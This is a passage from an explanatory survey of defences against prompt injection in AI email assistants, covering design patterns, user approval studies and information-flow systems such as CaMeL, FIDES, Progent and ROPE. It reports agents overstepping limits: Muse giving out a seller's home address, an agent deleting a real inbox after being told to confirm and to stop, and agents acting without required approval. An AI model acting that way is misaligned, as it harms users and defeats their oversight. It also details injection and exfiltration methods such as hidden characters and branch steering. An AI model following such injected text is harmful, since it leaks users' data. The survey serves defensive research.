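In an action selector, the model reads the user's request and picks from a fixed list of actions, which ordinary software carries out. The model never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot built this way could fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password settings. An injected email can't affect an email assistant built this way because no email reaches the model, but for the same reason the assistant can't summarise one. The developer also has to think of every useful action beforehand.

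The plan-then-execute pattern allows more. The model plans all its tool calls before it reads any outside content, then carries them out. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, it plans to read the calendar and email John. A hostile calendar invitation can't add a step, but it can rewrite the email that John receives. Harmless-looking tools can also do damage when an attacker chooses what they act on. If a file assistant plans only to search for files and move them, an injected document could still make it move sensitive ones to a public drive. An agent with a fixed plan also can't react when it finds something unexpected.

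Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a strictly limited answer, such as yes or no. Software or another model then combines the answers. If a user asks the assistant to send this month's invoices to the accounts department, one model per file decides whether the file is an invoice, and a later step emails the matches. An injection in a file can cause that file to be sent as an invoice, but it can't affect any other file. An attacker could do the same without an injection by making the file look like an invoice. The pattern suits only tasks that can be split into small questions about individual documents.

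Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and reads only trusted text, mainly the user's requests. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between them. To summarise the latest email, they work like this:

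1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under the name VAR1. It tells the privileged model the name but doesn't show it the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller has the quarantined model write one and stores it as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the controller puts the summary on the user's screen.

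The email can't steer the privileged model's tool calls because that model never reads it. The quarantined model may pass an answer back directly only if software can check it, for example when the answer must be one of five fixed categories. Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single bug that lets email text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

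With code-then-execute, the privileged model writes a short program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to quarantined models. A program is more flexible than a list of steps because it can loop over fifty messages or choose between two actions, but the model has to write the program correctly without seeing the data. CaMeL, the most secure of the ten defences that Ma and colleagues tested, extends this pattern.

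Context minimisation deletes text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from what remains. Anything the customer said that isn't in the query doesn't affect the reply. Context minimisation helps an email assistant mainly when the user has pasted a stranger's text into a request, because the plan-based and dual-model designs would treat that text as trusted.

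### A question about a project

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues applied these patterns to an assistant that can read and act on a user's email and calendar. They assume an attacker who can send the user emails and invitations, and who wants to steal data, send mail in the user's name or hide messages from the user. The patterns can protect some of their three sample requests much better than others.

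The easiest request is "What is the current status of Project A?" With a fixed plan, the assistant searches for recent mail about the project, reads it and displays a one-paragraph summary. If an attacker's email mentions Project A, the search will probably find it. The email can't make the assistant send or delete anything, because the plan has no such step, but it can make the summary wrong, for instance by adding a false report that the client has approved the budget or by causing the assistant to leave out a colleague's warning. If the screen loads images, the attack could also leak the other emails the assistant has just read, as EchoLeak did.

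The dual model design allows the same false answer, since the quarantined model writes it, but it keeps the hostile email out of later planning because the privileged model never has the email in its prompt. After a fixed plan has run, the email may still be in the conversation when the user next asks for something that involves sending mail, and it could then influence the new plan. A developer who prefers fixed plans can get the same benefit by having the model write each plan in a fresh context.

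A map-reduce design could limit the damage further. A separate model would read each email and return only "on schedule", "delayed" or "unclear", and software would list the results beside the senders' names. A hostile email could then falsify only its own entry, much as a dishonest email can mislead a human reader. However, the user would get a list instead of the explanation they wanted.

### An away notice to regular collaborators

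The user next asks, "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation next week." The assistant doesn't know in advance how many collaborators there are, so its plan needs a loop that finds them and sends each one the notice.

In a careless version, a model reads recent mail to decide who counts as a collaborator and then writes the away notice. An injected email can put the attacker's address on the recipient list, so the attacker learns when the user will be away. It can also change the notice, perhaps by adding a line that asks colleagues to approve a payment. It can't add a new kind of action, such as deleting a message. A dual-model design doesn't by itself keep the attacker off the list, because the quarantined model returns the addresses as a variable and the privileged model has the notice sent to them without seeing them.

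A well-written program avoids both problems. It prepares the notice from the user's own words before it opens the mailbox, so no email can alter the text. It then picks the addresses the user has written to most often, which takes counting but no language model. An injected email can't influence this choice either, because the program counts sent mail. Counting received mail or meetings would be less safe, since a stranger can send the user a hundred messages and invitations but can't make the user answer them.

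This is the best result the patterns give for any of the three requests, and it depends on the task, since sending the notice didn't require understanding what a stranger had written.

### A reply with whatever the sender wants

The hardest request is to "reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting", using whatever the user's recent mail contains. Suppose the sender is an attacker who politely asks for the company's profit forecast. Even an assistant that combines code-then-execute with quarantined models would do the following:

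1. A quarantined model reads the email and returns a description of what the sender wants.
2. The program searches the mailbox for the forecast.
3. Another quarantined model drafts a reply from the email and the search results.
4. The program sends the draft to the sender.

The user's request called for every one of these steps. The privileged model has read nothing hostile, and no tool call is unusual, yet the attacker now has the forecast. An ordinary question in the email was enough to get it, without any injection.

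An injection makes the theft harder to notice. The sender might ask in visible text when the user is free to meet, and ask for the forecast in hidden text. The reply could then suggest a meeting time and include the forecast in characters that don't appear on screen. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that both fixed plans and the dual model allow hidden data of this kind. A tampered reply could also carry another injection to a coworker's assistant.

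The other patterns don't solve the problem either. An action selector can't do the task at all. Context minimisation could delete the attacker's email before the assistant drafts the reply, leaving the drafting model with only a short description of the request and the search results. This would remove many hidden instructions, but the description would still include the request for the forecast. Map-reduce could limit replies to harmless types of answer, such as dates and times, but this would also rule out most of the replies the user wants.

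These patterns keep an outsider's text from influencing the assistant's decisions, but here the user has asked the assistant to let the outsider decide what to look up. Whether the sender should have the forecast depends on who the sender is and what the user would agree to, and none of the patterns includes a rule for judging that.

Meta's personal agent Muse made this mistake without any attacker. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb of Toronto let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September. When a buyer asked for the address, Muse gave out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup without telling him. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying, "Yep, I'm here!" A fixed plan would probably have allowed Muse to share the address, since a seller usually has to give the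 buyer one at some point, but Robb had no chance to decide who got it and when.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because its choice and order of actions should rarely depend on untrusted data. That holds for the three requests they consider, but not for action-open tasks such as "deal with my inbox", where the right actions depend on what the emails say.

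The user can often make a reply safe by specifying what to send and to whom. If the user writes "Send Julia the July invoice", a program can find the file and send it without any model reading Julia's email. An assistant could also tell the user what the sender seems to want and ask whether to send it, but the design's safety would then depend on how carefully the user answers.

### Drafts and confirmations

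An email assistant can require human approval in two main ways. An assistant limited to drafts has no tool for sending, so the user must open each draft in the mail program and send it. An assistant that asks for confirmation can send mail, but only after the user clicks a button. Drafts are safer when the user isn't paying attention, because an ignored draft stays unsent, while a user may click to confirm a message without reading it. The developer can also enforce the drafts-only limit outside the model by never giving the assistant permission to send.

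Confirmation is less reliable if the model helps decide when to ask for it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June. With "Needs approval" switched on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and its explanation was that it had inferred permission from the user's request. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without a permission prompt. An unrequested draft does little harm, but an unrequested email could do a lot, so ordinary software should decide when to ask.

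Telling the agent to ask first offers even less protection. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and kept going when told to stop.

Many people now face a practical choice between these forms. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reported in August 2026 that Claude can write and send Gmail messages, and that users can let it do so without asking permission. *How to let Claude send emails for you* (Vătu, 2026) reports that Claude can also forward and archive mail, and that users can require it to get their approval before it acts.

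### What a careful reader can catch

Someone who reads each draft closely can catch a wrong recipient, an attachment that doesn't belong, or a profit forecast in a reply about a meeting. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think a vigilant user would prevent many attacks, and that checking drafts takes fairly little effort on a desktop computer. Checking them by voice or on a smartwatch is much harder.

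Even a vigilant user can't see non-printing characters. Software should strip them from every draft, but an attacker can also hide a little information in the choice between two ordinary phrases. Users can't see omissions either. If the assistant drafts a reply approving a contract and leaves out a colleague's objection, the draft looks fine to anyone who hasn't read the colleague's email.

Requiring approval only for mail that leaves the company would stop direct theft by email, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker may want to write to one of the user's coworkers, for example to ask for approval of a security-sensitive action or to say that an alert can be ignored. The rule would also have let an assistant forward the fraudulent invoices of October 2026 without approval, since they were meant to stay inside the company.

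### How often people catch anything

Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. This is usually called approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

The largest measurements of how users respond to permission prompts come from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was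 about 17% when the prompt appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was making the case for replacing these prompts, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to read more carefully when questions are rare and concern the whole task, which suggests asking an email user about a few meaningful decisions instead of every step.

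Yan studied a case closer to an email assistant, in which people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of inbox, calendar and travel tasks. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked, on average, 59.6% of those seven. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant read private messages unrelated to the task, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

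This is much better than the coding testers managed, perhaps because there were only 18 prompts and each described the action in plain language. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 participants allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Nobody was attacking the assistant, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to a request an attacker had designed to look routine.

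Another 35 participants in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, but they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. A rule of "never" would have blocked such actions however tired the user was, but participants chose it for only 16 rules.

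Noticing an attack after it has happened is harder still. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 303 participants used simulated agents that had already been hijacked. In the email task, the agent sent private information in a reply and deleted the evidence. Of those who had seen only a general warning at the start, 9.3% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 15%. In a web search task, the same kind of alert raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues attribute the larger increase to search results being much easier to check. At most a few dozen people saw the alert in each task, so these percentages are rough.

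An alert should therefore include whatever the user needs to check, which for an outgoing email means the full recipient address, the text and a list of the messages the assistant drew on. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that poor user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the action would do, though an email is easier to judge than a line of code.

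Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, one interviewee described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. If an email assistant isn't allowed to send a file, the software should also stop it from pasting the file's contents into a message.

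### Letting another model approve

Anthropic's alternative to human approval is auto mode, in which an automated check reviews each action. On 22 October 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on several plans the following week. In the experiment with dangerous commands, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The human testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked only to 943.

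So an automated check is probably better than a tired person at spotting obvious danger, but it relies on a model's judgment and comes with no guarantee. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, the check still missed 7% of them after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

An unsafe email is also harder to detect than a dangerous command. A reply containing a profit forecast looks the same whether it goes to the company's auditor or to an impostor. Without information about who should have the forecast, an automated check can't reliably distinguish the two cases, but the user may be able to do so immediately.

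### Simpler restrictions

A developer can also enforce a few blunt limits in ordinary software. These limits hold no matter what the model does or how tired the user is. The table applies four of them, one at a time, to the three requests.

| Restriction | Question about Project A | Away notice | Reply with requested information | What an injected email can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sending outside the company | Works | Colleagues only | Colleagues only | Deceive colleagues, reach their assistants, falsify answers |
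| Fixed list of recipients | Works | People on the list only | People on the list only | Change what those people receive, falsify answers |
| No links or remote images in answers | Works | Works | Works | Misuse the send tool, falsify answers |
| Mail from known senders only | May miss news from outsiders | Works | Fails for new correspondents | Anything, if it arrives through a trusted person's account |

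A ban on sending email outside the organization suits an assistant for an office worker who mostly emails colleagues. For a private user, everybody is outside, so the ban amounts to removing the send tool. The software has to check who will receive a message as well as the address on it, because an internal mailing list may have outside members. The ban also doesn't stop data from leaving through an image or a link.

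With a fixed list, the user chooses the recipients and the model can't add any. The list should be short and carefully chosen. If it includes the user's accountant, an injected email could still make the assistant send the accountant a false payment request in the user's name. Letting the assistant reply only to whoever wrote the email doesn't give the same protection, because an attacker who writes the email can then receive the reply.

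Removing links and remote images blocks the method that EchoLeak and SearchLeak used to send data out. Willison originally advised allowing only links to approved sites that can't pass data on, but plain text is safer, since both attacks sent data out through approved sites. To let users still click through to a source, the software can add its own link to each email it retrieved, as long as the model can't control the address. Willison also imagined an injection that makes the assistant show the user a block of encoded text and tell them to paste it into a website for a funny picture. Plain text doesn't prevent this, though a user has to be quite trusting to do it.

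Limiting the assistant to mail from known senders is the only one of the four restrictions that keeps most hostile text away from the model. The software must verify where each message came from, since anyone can type a colleague's name into the sender field. Even then, hostile text can get through if a colleague forwards a stranger's email or attaches a stranger's document, or if an attacker takes over a known account, as in Alhindi's test with the supplier's invoice. The restriction also blocks much of the mail that people most want help with, such as enquiries from new customers.

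None of these limits stops an assistant from deleting a message or moving it to a folder the user never opens, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues list among the attacker's aims. An assistant that only answers questions and writes drafts needs neither ability. If the user wants help with filing, the software can keep deleted mail for a month and record every move in a log the model can't edit. An urgent warning could still go unread until the user checks that log.

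## Systems that track where data came from

A ban on outside mail stops a reply that contains the profit forecast, but it also stops one that only confirms a meeting. To tell the two apart, software has to track where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Security researchers call this information-flow control. They worked out its basic rules in the 1970s and have recently been adapting them to agents.

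### Labels and two rules

The software attaches a label to every piece of data the agent handles. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted, like the user's own request, or untrusted, like an email from a stranger. The other part lists who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, suggest taking an email's list from its sender and recipients, so nobody has to write it by hand.

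When the agent combines data, the result's label carries the restrictions of every source. If any source is untrusted, the result is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. A model's output gets the combined label of everything in its prompt, because it is hard to tell which parts of the prompt shaped the answer.

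Write I(x) for the trust label of a value x, and R(x) for the set of people who may read it. For a result built from x and y, I is trusted only if I(x) and I(y) both are, and R is the intersection R(x) ∩ R(y). Before each tool call, ordinary software then checks two rules:

- The action rule: the agent may make a consequential call f(a₁, …, aₙ) only if I(f) and every I(aᵢ) are trusted, where I(f) is the label of the decision to call f.
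- The reader rule: the agent may send data d to a set of recipients Q only if Q ⊆ R(d).

Untrusted data may not determine a consequential action, and data may go only to people already allowed to read it. Developers can relax the first rule for some of an action's arguments. For example, an assistant that sends a colleague a summary of a web page has to put untrusted text in the message, but the user can still decide whether to send it and to whom. *SPA* (2026) traces the two rules to classic models of computer security, Biba's for trust and Bell and LaPadula's for secrecy.

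Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to know the figures yet, has also written. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply can be read only by people allowed to read both, {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the software won't let the agent send it to Marco unsupervised. This works even if the model doesn't identify the sales figures as sensitive.

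The same rule would block a reply telling Marco only that Alex is away until Monday, because the label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it wrote. The action rule similarly stops an ordinary agent from taking any consequential action once it has read one stranger's email, because its whole prompt is then untrusted. Researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep. Practical systems therefore try to keep untrusted text out of the prompt of the model that chooses the actions.

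### CaMeL and the changed address

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, adds labels to the code-then-execute pattern. Suppose a user types, "Send Bob the draft contract. His address is in my notes from Tuesday's meeting." Several people can edit those notes, and one of them has replaced Bob's address with an attacker's. CaMeL's privileged model reads only the request and writes a program along these lines:

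```
notes = read_file("Tuesday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
contract = read_file("Draft contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time:

1. It fetches the notes and records that they came from a file other people can edit.
2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns the attacker's address. The address inherits the label of the notes.
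3. It fetches the contract, which the user, Bob and the company's lawyer may read.
4. Before sending, it checks the recipient against the contract's readers. The attacker isn't among them, so it blocks the email or, as TechSpot describes, asks the user to confirm.

The false note didn't change the program, which still read two files and tried to send one email. But without the check in the last step, the program would have sent the contract to the attacker. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) treats the fixed program and the check as separate protections. The first fixes which tool calls the program can make. The second governs the data that goes into those calls, and it depends on policies the developer writes.

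A strict action rule would also block the honest request, since Bob's real address comes from the same untrusted notes. But the reader rule allows the email if Bob's real address is already on the contract's list. If Bob has never had access to the contract, the software can't distinguish his address from the attacker's, so a person has to decide whether to send the email.

Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the CaMeL paper was an advance after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

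### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL blocks attacks very well in tests, but it completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reran CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw completed 59 and let four attacks through. The AutoDojo tests showed a similar drop in task completion.

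CaMeL also costs more to run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence. A company that pays by the token would therefore pay almost three times as much for the same task.

These results probably understate what CaMeL could do with a model from late 2026. The privileged model has to write a correct program without access to the data, which stronger models do better. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that stronger models tended to lose less usefulness, and the strongest lost a modest amount.

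Some published figures are too favorable for a different reason. They describe CaMeL with its policies switched off. Without them, CaMeL stops an injection from adding a tool call but would still send Bob's contract to the attacker. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report that CaMeL completes half as many AgentDojo banking tasks with the policies on.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which keeps the ordinary agent loop where the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides that data in a variable, as in the dual-model pattern, but the model can still read any trusted parts of the result.

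FIDES can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose the user asks the agent to add any meeting request in the last three emails to the calendar. The planning model first has the quarantined model answer only "yes" or "no" to whether there is a request. A hostile email can cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no can't carry an instruction to the planning model. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details and the planning model passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. The developer must still write a policy that lets a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email influence the next action.

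Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the limited answers. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

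Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent and 42% for an ordinary agent with the same checks. Hiding text in variables therefore recovers only some of the tasks lost to the checks. FIDES did worst on travel. The policies there allowed many tools to run even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completed, but FIDES completed fewer because GPT-4o used variables poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

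With the checks on, none of the attacks succeeded against FIDES, compared with 152 against the ordinary agent. With the checks off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the model from opening a variable and following instructions inside it. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use, so it may not get the same result.

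### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without labelling data. In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email with this week's to-do list requires. A language model turns the request into a policy that at first permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes also permitting the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack.

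An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect at once unless it permits something the current one doesn't, in which case somebody has to approve it. Later in the example, another email contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if the model follows it and proposes a send tool, the solver flags the change, and the approver can refuse it.

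Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. In *SecureClaw*'s rerun, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded (3.8%), and Progent completed 59 of the 97 tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. Progent did much worse on AgentDyn, where tasks repeatedly require tools not mentioned in the request.

The solver guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow unnoticed. It doesn't check whether the growth is legitimate, and in the example the real to-do list and the injection both arrive by email. Progent also doesn't track what goes into a message. If the user asks for a reply to a stranger, the policy has to allow email to that stranger, and a rule about the recipient won't stop the agent from including the profit forecast.

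### ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) is designed to handle tasks that stricter systems refuse. It lets the agent read emails in full and change its plan as it goes. The software checks only the sensitive arguments, such as the account that receives a payment, in tool calls that change something or send data out.

Before the agent starts, a language model called the router reads the user's request and decides which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as the account to pay. It can allow the request itself, a sender the user named, or the user's own records, such as past transactions. The router never reads outside content. While the agent works, software records where each piece of text came from, using evidence such as a verified sender address. The agent can pay an account only if the complete account number appears in an allowed source, so rewording an injection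 doesn't change whether the software accepts a particular account.

This allows some action-open tasks. In one test, the user asked the agent to follow instructions that John had just emailed about a GitHub repository. With ROPE, the agent completed the task because the user had named John, while two other defences blocked the task or hid John's email from the agent. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without protection. ROPE cut the success rate of the fixed attack from 49.6% to 0.3%.

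ROPE still blocks some ordinary requests. One user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, so ROPE blocked the payment. This is annoying but reasonable, because an attacker could have changed the number. A saved list of payees would solve the problem for every bill after the first.

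The result also depends on a capable router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, the router loosened 67 of the default rules instead of two, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any rule cut the rate to zero with every router they tried, but the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper ones.

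For email, the weakest point is probably trusting a named sender. If John forwards a stranger's message, the mail system correctly labels it as from John, and ROPE may accept an address that the stranger wrote. Software could strip quoted text first, but it can't recognise a sentence John has copied into his own message.

### Screens, shells and teams of agents

In 2026, researchers extended these designs to other kinds of agents. An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally looks at the screen before every click, so its actions are hard to plan in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie banner or a login page. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.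 On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

The attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy can't easily prevent it, because the software receives only an instruction to click at certain coordinates, which doesn't show what the click will do.

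Coding agents run commands in a shell, where information can pass through files and programs. *Flowsh* (2026) adds labels to the shell itself. Tasks took 25% longer on one set of tests and 34% longer on another, a modest slowdown compared with CaMeL's extra token use.

Protection can also fail when one protected agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL without additional policies. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained an injected instruction to send a copy to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinator both treated the injection as data. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

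Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by using separate channels for instructions and data, so that labels are kept during the handover. In their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the fixed version. The small difference between the last two rates shows that attacks through the handover seldom worked in that benchmark, but an attacker who knew how the agents were arranged could target it.

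Arranging a team of agents well can slow label creep but not prevent it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread between agents in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Labels spread more slowly when agents were directly connected, because fewer had to relay other agents' secrets, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Labels still spread as the work went on, and the agents had no way to remove them. The simulation used no language models, so it doesn't show how many real tasks would fail.

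### What the guarantees cover

With their policies switched on, CaMeL and FIDES guarantee more than a low attack success rate. An email can't choose a consequential tool call that the policy reserves for trusted data, and the agent can't copy private data to someone outside its list of readers. This holds for any wording and for any number of attempts. ROPE's guarantee is narrower, since it covers only the sources of the arguments it checks. All of these guarantees depend on assumptions that can fail in an office:

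| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The user wrote the request and is honest | A link fills in the request, as in SearchLeak, or the user pastes in a stranger's text |
| The labels are correct | A colleague's document contains an outsider's words |
| Every dangerous tool and argument has a rule | Someone adds a connector and writes no rule for it |
| The lists of readers match what the owner wants | Somebody shared a salary file with the whole company |
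| Labels survive storage and handovers | The agent saves a stranger's text as an ordinary note |

Even if every assumption holds, a hostile email can still corrupt a summary. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email makes the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the user's colleague. The system could also require the message text to be trusted, but then the agent could no longer send anyone a summary of outside mail.

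Information can also leak without anyone copying it. Suppose a program sends a supplier the word "yes" only if the budget exceeds a million pounds. The message contains no private data, but it reveals something about the budget. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak or leaks through timing. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger rule but rejected it as too restrictive, because once the agent had read a secret, it could do hardly anything an outsider could observe.

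CaMeL tries to track such conditions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. CaMeL marks a variable as secret if a program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. But if the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value also reveals something about the secret. An attacker normally can't write CaMeL's programs, so the gap poses little risk to an ordinary user, but it shows how hard it is to track labels correctly. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing CaMeL's restricted form of Python with a simpler language that is easier to analyse.

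Garby and colleagues designed a language for writing agents, with a computer-checked proof that its labels spread correctly. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did when run without its policies. The proof is valuable, but it can't establish that the rules for each tool are the ones the user needs.

The attacks that got past ROPE did harm within the actions it permitted. Ma and colleagues found 51 successful fixed attacks across all their benchmarks and models. In 23, the harm was in the agent's answer to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In another 21, the agent put harmful content into a permitted action. For instance, one user asked the agent to send Alice a summary of an article, and the agent also sent her a phishing link from the article. In the remaining seven,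 the user had left a sensitive detail to be filled in entirely from a source that the attacker could write to.

### Releasing private data on purpose

The reader rule prevents the agent from telling people things they weren't already allowed to know, but people often write emails to share such information. When an auditor asks for the profit forecast, a useful reply has to include it, even if the auditor isn't yet on its list of readers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to release selected sensitive information, and that cautious restrictions can stop them from finishing such tasks.

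Security researchers call a deliberate release declassification. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel allows it when the agent decided to post on the basis of trusted data alone. Otherwise, the software checks whether everyone in the channel could already read the content. If not, it asks the user and identifies the people who would gain access. Applied to email, the policy would work like this:

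| Situation | Did untrusted text influence the decision? | Could the recipient already read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types "Send Julia the July invoice" | No | No | The agent sends it |
| A client asks about a thread the client was copied on | Yes | Yes | The agent replies |
| The company's auditor asks for the forecast | Yes | No | The software asks the user |
| A stranger posing as the auditor asks for the forecast | Yes | No | The software asks the user |

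The software can't tell the last two cases apart unless someone has specified who the auditor is. The company could write a rule that lets the auditor's verified address receive documents from the finance folder until the audit ends. The agent could then answer the auditor without asking the user, but would still send the impostor's request to the user for approval. If an attacker took over the auditor's mailbox, though, the rule would let the attacker receive those documents too.

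Even a reply about a meeting reveals private information, since it draws on the user's calendar. A sensible standing rule would let anyone learn when the user is free but not why the user is busy. Software can enforce this by allowing the calendar tool to return only a few dates and times. A stranger could still find out when the user is away, but most people would accept that in exchange for not having to arrange meetings by hand.

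Someone has to approve each release of data that no rule covers. Information-flow control makes these requests rarer and more specific than "Allow this action?", because the software can show which document would go to which new reader. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that consults the data's owner only when it has found a real question of permission. *APPA* (2026) describes Prudentia, a successor to FIDES. Prudentia shows the planning model the labels and policies so that it can look for a plan that complies with them. It also lets the model choose between vouching for untrusted data and asking the user, but letting the model vouch for data makes security depend partly on its judgment again.

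Asking the user for approval isn't a guarantee either, since the participants in Yan's study let through many actions they hadn't requested. People might catch more of these if the approval question named the forecast and the recipient, but an impostor will choose an address that looks like the auditor's.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

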